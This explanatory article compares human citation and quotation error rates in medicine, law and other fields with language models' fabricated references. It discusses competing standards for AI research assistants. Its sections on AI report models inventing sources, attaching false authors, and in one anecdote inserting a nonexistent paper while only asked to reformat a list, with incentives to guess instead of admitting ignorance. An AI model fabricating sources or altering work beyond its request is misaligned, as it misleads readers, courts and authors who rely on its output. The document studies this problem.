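# Human error rates in citation and quotation as a baseline for judging AI fabrication

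## Kinds of citation error and how they are counted

Citation errors are mistakes in how a scholarly article, court filing or similar document cites its sources. They include wrong page numbers, findings credited to sources that do not contain them, and references to sources that were never published. Researchers were counting such errors in medical journals by the 1970s, long before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to produce text with references. Some of the references these models produce are to sources that do not exist. Judging how much worse this is than human error requires a human baseline, the error rate of people doing the same work. The two rates are comparable only if they count the same kind of error and use the same denominator, which rates in the literature on citation often do not.

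### Errors in citing real works

A citation has two parts that can go wrong separately. The reference identifies a work by its author, title, year and page. The quotation is whatever the citing author says the work shows, and in this literature the word covers paraphrase and summary as well as words in quotation marks. *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?* (de Lacey, Record and Wade, 1985) used the word this way and checked 50 references from one issue of each of six medical journals against the originals.

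A bibliographic error is a wrong detail in a reference to a real work. Most delay the reader by a few minutes, but one that de Lacey and colleagues retell stayed in the literature for some 50 years. An abstracter mistook the opening words of an 1887 Czech title, "O uplavici" (on dysentery), for the author's name. An American indexer later credited the imaginary O. Uplavici with a doctorate.

A quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the claim attached to it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, describe the usual division into minor and major errors. In a minor error, the author gets a fact wrong but the claim still stands, as when a paper in the 1985 survey referred to "42 patients" and its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all.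 One letter-writer in the survey stated that several studies had found the immediate memory span intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, but one of the two sources cited was a paper on rehabilitation after brain injury that never mentioned patients with the syndrome. Baethge and Jergas make a minor quotation error of their own when they retell this example, because they write that the "sources", in the plural, do not mention the condition.

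Using only two grades hides a judgment about how serious some errors are. The 1985 survey had a middle grade, "slightly misleading", for cases such as a claim that eating less lowered blood pressure in obese patients, when the study had also cut their salt intake. The survey considered any misleading error important, whether slight or serious. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) sorted the same data into two grades and counted the slightly misleading cases as minor.

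Secondary quotation means citing a work for a finding it only repeats from another source. For example, an author in the 1985 survey cited a 1965 paper for the estimate that 6–9% of all preschool children poisoned themselves in the mid-1960s. The 1965 paper had taken that figure from an older study of one- to four-year-olds in a single urban population in 1957–58. Reviewers disagree about whether secondary quotation is an error. Baethge and Jergas include it in their total, while Mogull keeps it separate because a claim taken second-hand may still be true.

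An author can also mislead readers by faithfully reporting a source that has been withdrawn. A letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described heart disease found at post-mortem in two marathon runners. In 1976 the journal's correspondence column carried a retraction because nobody had performed a post-mortem on one runner and no written record of one existed for the other. The original statements still appeared in two journals in 1982, in support of a claim about why marathon runners die. De Lacey and colleagues point out that this is not misquotation, and a survey that only compares claims with sources will miss it.

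### The legal taxonomy

Lawyers cite more exactly than medical authors, which creates more ways to be wrong. An American case citation gives the parties' names, then the volume, series and first page of the published reports. It often adds a pinpoint citation, or pincite, which gives the exact page said to support the claim. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, derived five types of citation error from court filings.

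| Legal type | What is wrong | Example | Nearest type in scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | No real case matches | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", from a plaintiff without a lawyer in Nevada | Nonexistent reference |
| Case name mismatch | Name and report number belong to different real cases | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Bibliographic error |
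| Incorrect pincite | Right case, wrong page | Page 511 in place of 514 (a change the researchers made for a test) | Bibliographic error |
| Verbatim misquote | The words in quotation marks are not in the case | A sentence on courts' power to punish bad faith, absent from *Chambers v. NASCO* | Minor or major quotation error, depending on the sense |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the proposition | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on proving defamatory words that the opinion does not discuss | Major quotation error |

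The verbatim misquote doesn't fit the scholarly scheme well. To build their test cases, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words of a genuine quotation with synonyms, preserving its meaning. A medical surveyor might well consider that change trivial, but it might matter to a judge reading words attributed to the Supreme Court. The types can also overlap, since one citation may contain both a wrong name and an invented quotation. The list omits cases that a later court has overruled, which are the closest legal equivalent of retracted papers.

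### When a garbled reference counts as a nonexistent one

A nonexistent reference names a work that nobody published or a case that no court decided. The definition sounds clean until a reference turns up with a real title and invented authors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers and sorted the responses into four groups:

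- verifiable, if the title matched a real paper and an identifier led to it;
- partial match, if the title was real but no identifier led to the paper;
- fabricated, if the title appeared in none of four indexes;
- declined, if the model supplied no reference.

This scheme counts a reference to a real paper as verifiable even if it has the right first author and invented coauthors, a common pattern in their results; they scored the authors separately. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a survey of computing-education papers, instead lists a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors as "hallucinated". Liu and colleagues likewise count a mismatched case name as a hallucination when they test models. A garbled reference to a real work can therefore raise the fabrication rate in one study but not in another.

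Automated searches complicate the count because a program can establish only that it failed to find a title. The reference may not exist, or it may be badly parsed or merely obscure. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, ran a checker over 2.2 million citations in artificial intelligence and computer security papers. It flagged 2,530, and the researchers checked these by hand and judged 739 invalid, fewer than one in three. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead measured the share of unmatched references before language models were widely used, treated it as the ordinary rate of matching failures, and attributed only the later excess to the models. This gives an estimate for a whole literature but cannot show whether any particular reference is real.

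### How a model writes a reference to nothing

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on what is likely to come next. When it works closed-book, meaning without a search, it combines author names, title phrases and venues that tend to occur together, as Xu and colleagues describe. The rigid format of a reference is also easy to reproduce. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and got a nonexistent 2010 article by Chitturi and three coauthors, complete with volume and page numbers. The journal is real, at least two of the surnames belong to real marketing researchers, and a real paper's title opens with the same words. In Niimi's test of 100 references, the model reproduced those for papers with more than about a thousand citations almost word for word, and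 did much worse on obscure papers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation for fabrication. Some facts follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. Their example is birthdays, and the author list of a little-read paper is much the same. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They argue that later training does not fix this because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score. When they asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

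A model with retrieval searches a database or the web before it writes, so it can find a real record, but it may still fill in parts of the reference from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models web search and asked them for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for very recent papers than for famous ones, though a model relying on search alone should have handled both about equally well. Errors dropped when the models corrected their entries against records that a separate program fetched from bibliographic databases. Even a perfect record only removes errors in the reference and doesn't show whether the paper says what the model claims it says.

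### Units

Surveys of medical articles usually report errors per quotation or per reference, and the two rates differ because one reference can support several claims. Mogull mentions a reference that a single article quoted 13 times, though the average is about one and a half quotations per reference. Many older surveys divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references checked and called the result a percentage. Mogull recalculated the rates for 15 of these surveys, partly estimating the number of quotations, and found that the same 804 errors amounted to 0.241 per reference but 14.5% of quotations.

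Counting by paper changes the error rate far more. The 739 invalid citations that Xu and colleagues confirmed are about one in 3,000 citations, but they appear in 1.07% of the papers. Both figures are correct, so a writer can alarm or reassure readers by choosing which one to report.

Tests of models often count errors per response, so the error rate depends on whether they include prompts the model declined. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a fabricated reference in 10.2% of all responses, the lowest share of any model, but it declined about half the prompts. Among the responses that contained a reference, the share was 21.3%.

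Court cases involving fabricated citations are usually reported as a count of filings. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 such filings, but this count is not an error rate, because it depends on how many filings lawyers and litigants submitted and how often somebody noticed the fabrications. Their laboratory test instead measures errors per citation. Newer models put more citations into each document, so even if the error rate per citation stayed the same, each brief would contain more bad citations.

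A denominator can also leave out some references. In 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical articles. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the audit verified only the references with a standard identifier, about 97.1 million of 125.6 million. It would not have counted a fabricated reference that had no identifier.

Rates in different units therefore cannot be compared directly. Scholars make major errors in about 8% of quotations, which means the source fails to support the claim, while the 10.2% above is the share of answers that name a paper no index contains. A model could improve on either figure and still do badly on the other.

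Converting between units takes an assumption about how errors spread. Suppose each quotation in a paper has an 8% chance of being a major error, independently of the rest. The chance that all 40 quotations in a paper are free of major errors is 0.92 multiplied by itself 40 times, about 0.04, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.92⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

A paper of this length would contain 3.2 major errors on average. Nearly every human-written paper would therefore fail a standard of "no major error anywhere in the document", even though more than nine in ten quotations are free of such errors.

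Real errors are not independent. An author who misreads a source may repeat the mistake each time the source comes up, and an author who cites from memory or from other people's reference lists will do so throughout. Errors also pass between papers. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid citations in different articles, and *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) suggests that repetition makes a wrong claim easier for even a careful author to accept. Clustering does not change the average of 3.2 errors, but it lowers the share of papers affected. In an extreme case, if half of all papers had a 16% error rate and the other half had none, the overall rate would still be 8%, but only about 50% of papers would contain a major error.

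The *Lancet* audit found the same pattern for nonexistent references. According to a 2026 press release from the University of Eastern Finland, one of whose researchers took part, the auditors found 4,046 of them in 2,810 articles. If these had been randomly distributed among 2.5 million articles, nearly every one would have been in a different article, and about 4,000 articles would have been affected. One article had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but such extreme cases are rare. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a few heavily contaminated manuscripts accounted for the rise, but found that most of it came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references. They also found much higher rates among solo authors and small teams than among large teams.

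## Three views of the standard AI citations should meet

Few people who argue about fabricated references say what error rate an AI research assistant should meet. They mostly argue about whether an author who cites a nonexistent paper deserves a correction, a retraction or a ban. Their answers still imply three views of the standard for the tool. On the parity view, an assistant is good enough if it errs no more often than a competent person doing the same work. On the near-zero view, it should almost never cite a source that does not exist, however often people make other mistakes. On the third view, the draft need not meet any standard, as long as somebody checks the document before submitting it.

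### Parity with people

The parity view takes human accuracy as the standard. In *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations in medical articles were incorrect and found no improvement over the previous decade. Doctors and researchers rely on this literature anyway. If an assistant made the same kinds of mistake less often, refusing to use it would leave more errors in print. It would also be strange to demand more accuracy from software than editors have ever got from authors.

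Builders of literature-search systems come closest to adopting this yardstick. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe PaperQA2, a system from the research organization FutureHouse that searches for papers, ranks passages from them and writes an answer with citations. They worry that language models may not be accurate enough for scientific research, and say that existing tests often lack a comparison with people, so they ran one. Experts who did not know whether each statement came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia judged 13.5% of statements in PaperQA2's articles on genes to be cited but unsupported, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia's. Skarlinski and colleagues never write that beating people is enough, but they offer the comparison as the answer to their concern about accuracy.

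Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader claim in May 2025. Business Today (2025) quoted Amodei as saying that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". The evidence Amodei cited came from factual quizzes, which reveal little about citations.

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, made a similar point about law in a 2024 opinion excerpted by the National Law Review: "Flesh-and-blood lawyers hallucinate too." He had in mind lawyers who shade facts or leave out rulings that hurt their case, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The remark is a weaker defense of AI citations than it seems, because Newsom was defending the use of language models to find the ordinary meaning of words in legal documents. He thought hallucination was most worrying when someone asks a specific question with a specific answer,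 and a request for a case that supports a proposition is that kind of question.

Other lawyers base their argument on how rare fabrications are. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American incidents with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023. That is one in 41,000, which Clio calls "extraordinarily rare". Clio sells legal AI, but it acknowledges the figure's two main weaknesses. The count covers only fabrications that somebody caught, and the denominator includes every case, with or without AI. If people had used a chatbot in one case in ten, and courts had noticed one fabrication in ten, the rate among AI-assisted cases would be 100 times higher, about one in 410. Clio also gives no rate for lawyers working without AI, so its figure doesn't show that AI matches their accuracy.

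Few people openly defend parity as a complete standard for citations, which would let an assistant invent sources as long as its total error rate matched a person's. The closest are academics who objected in May 2026 when arXiv, the preprint server, announced a ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, though none of them says outright that invented sources are acceptable on those terms. Luca Ambrogioni, who teaches AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, wrote, "Errors can slip in when using any tools. We aren't perfect" (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations*). Ambrogioni objected to the size of the penalty, and conceded that false citations were more serious than stray pasted text.

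Parity also leaves open which people AI should match. Skarlinski and colleagues used Wikipedia's volunteers for one test. For another, they hired people who had or were studying for doctorates to answer questions from the literature, gave them about a week and paid them by the question. PaperQA2 beat this second group on the share of attempted answers that were right, but not on the share of all questions answered correctly. A buyer could therefore call the same system superhuman or equal to humans. A single error rate would also let an assistant make up for some invented sources by getting more page numbers right. Amodei's suggestion that AI errs in "more surprising ways" is a reason not to allow this.

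### Near-zero tolerance for nonexistent references

The second view treats a nonexistent reference as different in kind from a slip. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, accept the use of language models for grammar and formatting, which they compare to using a spellchecker. They treat citations differently because a citation links a claim to evidence that a reader can verify, and an invented source breaks that link. They conclude that inserting such references without verifying them is "indistinguishable from falsification", which the two main professional societies in computing treat as misconduct.

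Bienz and colleagues base their case for a difference in kind on citations in the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. They found no "mysterious" citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025. Some of the 38 referred to real papers under reworded titles, so fewer were wholly invented. The rise from zero is still hard to attribute to ordinary carelessness, unless authors became much more careless in four years. Bienz and colleagues could not prove that AI wrote any particular citation.

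Xu and colleagues write that human citation errors typically came from carelessness or negligence, whereas a language model produces false references systematically, as a by-product of how it writes. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a model has no intention to deceive either, and an author who pastes in its output unchecked is also careless. Xu and colleagues also mention earlier studies that reported citations to entirely nonexistent sources before generative AI.

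Despite this objection, AI errors can be "systematic" in the sense that they share a bias. Zhao and colleagues matched invented references to the real scholars they credited, and found that these scholars had 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable real citations. Independent mistakes by thousands of authors would partly cancel out, but errors from a few widely used models can all be biased in the same direction. An AI error rate that matched the human one would not reveal this bias.

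The wording that best fits the second view also comes from Zhao and colleagues, who write that nonexistent references should occur with "near-zero probability in carefully produced scholarly work". They were explaining why such references are a clean measure of unchecked AI output, and did not propose a limit. But the same reasoning can be used to set one. An author who has the paper open will not cite one that does not exist, so a competent person's rate for this error is close to zero. If parity is applied to each type of error separately, it therefore means near-zero tolerance for nonexistent references.

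Some conference organizers already apply the standard to everyone. The program chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 conference rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after experts confirmed that each cited nonexistent literature. They called this a breach "whether human-authored or LLM-generated" (ACL, 2026). Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, want journals to retract any paper that contains a hallucinated reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

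The board of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, took a softer line after an outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 of its 2025 papers. In a statement printed by Fortune (2026), the board said the papers' contents were "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, replied that the board should ask what it would do about invented experimental results. Jessica argues that references support claims, so an invented reference is invented evidence. On this argument, it does not matter how many there are or whether the proofs are correct.

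Retracting a paper over invented references goes too far when those references support nothing important. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on the citation's role in supporting the results. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, agrees. He would retract the audit's extreme case, an article with 18 invented references, but thinks a correction may be fairer where one or two are incidental. This is a good argument about punishment, but it doesn't help much in setting a standard for an AI assistant, because a tool that invents background references can't reliably avoid inventing important ones.

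### Judging the checked document

Clio calls fabricated citations rare, but it bases its advice on a lawyer's duty to supervise. It argues that this duty covers a typist, a junior associate and a chatbot alike because the lawyer signs for the work of all three. Several American states are writing rules about AI, which Clio thinks are mostly unnecessary: "We need lawyers to follow existing rules."

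Editors and archivists reason the same way. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, told authors when he announced the ban that they are responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reads the policy as a restatement of author responsibility that still permits AI tools. The ACL chairs ask authors to confirm by hand that every source they cite exists and is relevant, which requires much more than searching for the title. Bauchner and Rivara also base their case for retraction on authors' responsibility for the whole paper. The second and third views often lead to the same penalty.

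They differ over the assistant. If a share *e* of the references in a draft are wrong, and checking catches and corrects a share *r* of those, the share still wrong in the finished document is

*e* × (1 − *r*).

If 10% of the references in an assistant's draft are wrong and a check catches 95% of those errors, 0.5% of the references remain wrong. If another assistant's draft has 2% wrong and a check catches half of them, 1% remain wrong. On the third view, the first document is better, even though its assistant made more errors and left more for the checker to catch.

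The formula assumes the two quantities are independent, but they may not be. Clio describes a brief with 19 citations, the fourteenth of which is invented. A reviewer who finds the first several accurate starts to trust the rest and misses the invented one. Clio offers this as an observation about lawyers and gives no measurements. If this is right, reviewers check a better assistant's citations less carefully, which offsets some of the improvement.

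James Miller, an economist at Smith College, raises the more practical question of whether every coauthor must check every citation. Economics papers have several authors, some of them very busy, and one may be unable to judge a source that is in a foreign language or outside their field. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for work on research integrity, answers that checking references is now easy (Grove, 2026, *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*). He is right about checking that a source exists, which any coauthor can do in a minute without knowing the field, but checking that it supports the claim still requires someone who can read it.

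People without lawyers may be unable to do even the easy part of checking. They account for more than 60% of the American incidents in Clio's count, and many court opinions are behind paywalls. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, therefore ask courts to open access to them. They also want AI companies to build citation checks into their free products and to have weaker models decline legal work they cannot do. Their argument is a serious problem for the third view in its pure form, because a duty to check protects the court only if the person who owes it can check. Some of the standard has to apply to the tool.

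### Is an invented source worse than a misreported one?

Near-zero tolerance for fabricated references treats them as worse than quotation errors, and that needs a justification. Miller, who used to spend days checking citations as a student editor of the *Stanford Law Review*, thinks they are much less serious. Miller told Grove that listing a reference AI made up is like driving 3 mph over the limit, because such references are "so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature". Miller considers it "much worse" to cite a real source for something it does not say.

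The argument depends on which errors a lookup can find. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, give examples involving the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A library search would expose a citation to a 1998 book on ethics that Kuhn never wrote, but not a claim about ethical standards wrongly credited to his real book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

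*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study of legal research tools, reaches Miller's conclusion from the other side of the debate, out of concern that vendors were promising too much. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", meaning that the links led to real documents. The study points out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, would meet that definition. Its own definition of hallucination also includes citing a real case for a claim the case does not support. It calls such errors "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright" because they are harder to spot. Zhao and colleagues, who audited only nonexistent references, agree that misused real ones are more common and harder to detect.

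The word "obviously" is the weak point in Miller's view. All 38 citations that Bienz and colleagues found had passed peer review. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the invented references in the *Lancet* audit were correctly formatted, on topic and credited to real researchers. An error that one lookup would expose does no less damage than any other if nobody checks.

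The lookup may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. Bienz and colleagues could not find one title at the place cited, but they found it on ResearchGate, a site where users upload papers, attached to an unfinished text with empty figures. The upload date was the submission deadline for the paper that cited it.

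Those who think inventing a reference is worse than misreporting one usually care less about the harm it does than about what it reveals of the author's conduct. A scholar can read a paper in good faith and still misreport it, but cannot have read a paper that does not exist. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who reports suspected fabrications in education journals, told Grove that fabrication shows authors "just throwing in references without reading the work". Sanders extends the suspicion to the paper's data. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes Dietterich as saying that if authors plainly did not check what a model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

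Some evidence supports the wider suspicion. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the rate of nonexistent references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though moderators do not systematically audit reference lists. Invented references and other faults therefore seem to occur together. This correlation was found across thousands of manuscripts, however, and is a poor basis for judging any one of them.

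Jessica describes a case that shows how the inference can fail. A friend, rushing to meet a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it to fix minor formatting problems. The model added a paper that did not exist and listed the friend among its authors, alongside well-known researchers. The friend may have read every real source on the list. But the invented entry did prove that nobody reread the list after the model changed it, and Jessica considers that enough.

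People who don't use AI also cite work they haven't read. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that a substantial fraction of citations are copied from other papers by authors who never consulted the original. These authors will usually cite a real paper, but may well misreport it. An invented source is clearer proof that the author didn't read it, but authors may also not have read many of the real sources they cite.

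Resnik and Hosseini make the most careful case that inventing a source is worse than misreporting one. They argue that a nonexistent reference can amount to research misconduct under US federal rules if an AI tool produced it, the citation serves as data, and the researcher showed indifference to a known risk by not checking. Citations serve as data mainly in review articles and in studies of the literature itself. If a review reports that 5 of 100 articles mention a particular side effect of a drug, and none of the five exists, the reviewer has fabricated a finding. Resnik and Hosseini count misreporting a real source as poor scholarship, not misconduct.

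The example is almost as good an argument against the distinction. If the five articles were real but never mentioned the side effect, the review would contain the same false finding, and patients and doctors would be no better off. Inventing the articles fits the legal definition of fabrication, which is making up data, and recklessness is easier to prove because a minute's search would have exposed the error. Both are sound reasons to punish the two cases differently, but neither makes a misreported source less harmful to a reader.

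In court, the standard tends to depend on how an error affects the reader. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson say that fabricating a citation and misrepresenting a case both amount to pointing to made-up law. A judge misled by either has applied a rule that does not exist. It makes sense to be strictest about invented sources, because they are easy to detect and an assistant has little excuse for them, but misreporting needs its own limit too.

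### Facts that would settle part of the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much less to trust an author after one bad reference, but much of it depends on facts. Parity with humans is only as demanding as the human error rate, and Mohammad Hosseini, Resnik's coauthor, told Nature that citations had "so many inaccuracies" before generative AI. A high human error rate makes it easier for an assistant to pass, which also strengthens the complaint that the test is too easy.

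Near-zero tolerance relies on the belief that people hardly ever invented references. Resnik and Hosseini call this a hypothesis and say they know of no article or news story about a person doing so. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson say invented legal citations were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. If the older studies that Xu and colleagues mention showed that people often invented references, AI and human citation errors would differ in frequency rather than in kind.

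Law may need separate treatment, because the opposing side has a motive to check a brief's citations. Clio cites a 2025 California appeal in which the court sanctioned one side for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees because it had not noticed the fabrications. Journal reviewers don't face that kind of pressure, but that doesn't mean lawyers cite more accurately.

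Forecasts differ on whether models will stop inventing references. Miller expects invented references to vanish within years or even months. Bienz and colleagues also think wholly invented ones will probably disappear. They could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one, though its citations still had wrong authors and dead identifiers. Resnik and Hosseini doubt that the problem will ever go away completely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with web search still fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. As that rate approaches zero, a near-zero standard will become easier to meet but less useful to a buyer deciding which assistant to trust.

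The third view depends on what checkers catch in practice. According to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, a database lookup can find only two of the five types of legal error: nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Finding the other three requires the text of the opinion. A firm that only did lookups could honestly say it had checked every citation and still file a brief full of real cases that do not support its argument.

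## How often scholars misreport what their sources say

In medical journals, about one quotation in six misreports its source in some way, and about one in twelve cites a source that does not support the claim at all. These are Baethge and Jergas's pooled estimates, and on the parity view an AI assistant would have to match them. The overall error rate depends heavily on what researchers count as an error and what they use as the denominator. The rate of unsupported claims has been similar in several fields, so it is the better standard for an assistant.

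### The pooled estimate for medicine

Baethge and Jergas looked for every study that had checked quotations in the medical literature against their sources. They found 46, published between 1985 and 2024 and covering about 32,000 quotations in 22 medical fields. Overall, 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%). Major errors made up 8.0% of quotations, minor errors 7.8% and secondary quotations 5.3%. These figures add up to more than 16.9% because they come from different sets of studies, and only 18 of the 46 reported secondary quotation.

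The confidence interval applies to the average across studies. Single studies vary far more, so Baethge and Jergas also give a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true rate in a new study 95% of the time. It runs from 5 to 46%. They pooled the rates as log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On that scale the average is −1.59 and the variance between studies is 0.493, with about 0.011 more for uncertainty in the average itself. The interval is therefore roughly

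−1.59 ± 2.0 × √(0.493 + 0.011) ≈ −3.01 to −0.17,

which converts back to 5% and 46%. An assistant that misreported 12% of its sources would beat the average medical author but might do worse than the authors in a particular specialty. Mogull puts the rate at 4.1% in one survey of psychiatry journals and 34.2% in one of orthopedic journals.

Some of this spread reflects the choice of journals. A second orthopedic survey, two years later, found errors in only 17.9% of quotations. Two journals appeared in both surveys, and their error rates were nearly the same each time, at 22.8 and 20.0% in one journal and 15.8 and 16.2% in the other. So the large gap between the surveys came mostly from the journals they did not share.

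Error rates have not measurably fallen since 1985, when de Lacey and colleagues found errors in 15% of 300 references and called 6.3% seriously misleading. Baethge and Jergas estimate an almost exactly flat trend, though the margin of error allows for a fall from 17% to about 13% in ten years, or a rise to about 20%. Papers in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, had slightly fewer errors. The correlation was only −0.25, and Baethge and Jergas advise readers not to rely on a journal's prestige.

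### Errors per reference and per quotation

Ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) pooled 28 studies and found a total error rate of 25.4%. Nearly all of the drop to 16.9% comes from counting errors per quotation instead of per reference, not from more accurate quotation. For the 2025 figure, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in the 22 studies that didn't report it by multiplying their number of references by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference in the studies that reported both. When they applied this correction to the original 28 studies, the total fell to 17.0%.

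Mogull's 14.5% comes from a similar correction, with a factor of 1.66. Mogull also left out secondary quotation and surveys of a single journal, which makes the review narrower than the other two. About two-thirds of the errors were major, or 9.4% of all quotations.

The correction may go too far. The 22 studies that needed it have an average error rate of 12.7% after correction and about 20% before, while the 24 that didn't need it average 21.5%. Some researchers may have checked only one quotation for each reference. In that case the number of references already equals the number of quotations checked, and multiplying it understates the error rate. Mogull found that one of ten such studies had graded only the first quotation of each source, four had recorded the most serious error among several, one had recorded the least serious, and four did not explain what they did. The two groups of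 studies may also differ in other ways. Baethge and Jergas call their method conservative, which seems right, and the true average for medicine could plausibly be between 17% and 21%.

### Outside medicine

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 citations from journals including *Nature* and *Science* and reported an error rate of 25%. According to a breakdown in Times Higher Education, the source did not substantiate the claim in 8.5% of citations and only partly substantiated it in another 3.6%. The remaining 12.9% were claims that no outside source could have substantiated. For example, authors may write that they used the methods of an earlier paper, but the earlier paper cannot show whether they did. Most readers would accept such a citation as a pointer to the methods, and without this group the error rate is about 12%.

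The same two researchers and a colleague then took citations from five history journals and sorted them by whether the source substantiated the claim fully, partially or not at all (Cumberledge, Smith and Riley (2021), in *Selected Citations from American Historical Review, Economic History Review, Isis*). Again, about a quarter were not fully substantiated. Michael Douma, a historian, wrote that this rate "seems high, but not improbable" and mentioned innocent causes, such as authors mixing up footnotes while revising a paragraph (Douma (2023), in *History’s Footnote Problem*). Since the same team found almost the same rate in two very different fields, the rate may reflect their method as much as the habits of scientists and historians.

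The largest hand-checked sample of citations outside medicine comes from psychology. For *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024) compared 3,347 claims in eight leading journals with the original findings. They judged that 9.5% of the claims completely mischaracterized the source and 9.3% left out an important nuance. One article cited a study as evidence that risky behavior is less common among first-generation Latino immigrants than among later generations, but the study found no evidence of this.

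Ard Lazonder and Noortje Janssen checked references in 500 education articles from 244 journals and found that 85% of the references were correct. Half the errors were minor slips, according to Radboud University's *Educational researchers quite good at citing each other*. Error rates appear to be somewhat lower in the environmental sciences, where much of the total is secondary quotation. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) reviews a marine biology survey with a total error rate of 13.6%, more than half of it secondary quotation, and a physical geography survey with a total of 10.2%, including 4.2 percentage points of secondary quotation.

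Wakeling and colleagues also ran their own survey. They emailed almost 128,000 researchers, showed each one a real citation of their work in its paragraph, and got 2,648 replies (about 2%). Of those who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. When asked whether their article supported the claim, 6.5% said it was unrelated and 1.6% said it contradicted the claim. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Wakeling and colleagues attribute the low response rate mostly to spam filters, which would bias the results less because filtering doesn't depend on whether a citation is accurate.

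They found no statistically significant difference between disciplines and suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their methods differed. The finding fits the results from general science and history, but it is weak evidence about the humanities because four-fifths of the respondents worked in the health or life sciences and only 156 in the social sciences and humanities combined.

| Field | Source | Sample | All errors | Source does not support the claim |
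|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, 1985 | de Lacey and colleagues | 300 references | 15% | 6.3% |
| Medicine, 15 studies | Mogull | 5,535 quotations (partly estimated) | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Medicine, 46 studies | Baethge and Jergas | about 32,000 quotations | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| General science | Smith and Cumberledge | 250 citations | 25% | 8.5% |
| Psychology | Cobb and colleagues | 3,347 claims | 18.8% | 9.5% |
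| Education | Radboud University | 500 articles | 15% | about 7.5% |
| All fields, judged by cited authors | Wakeling and colleagues | 2,648 citations | 16.6% | 8.1% |

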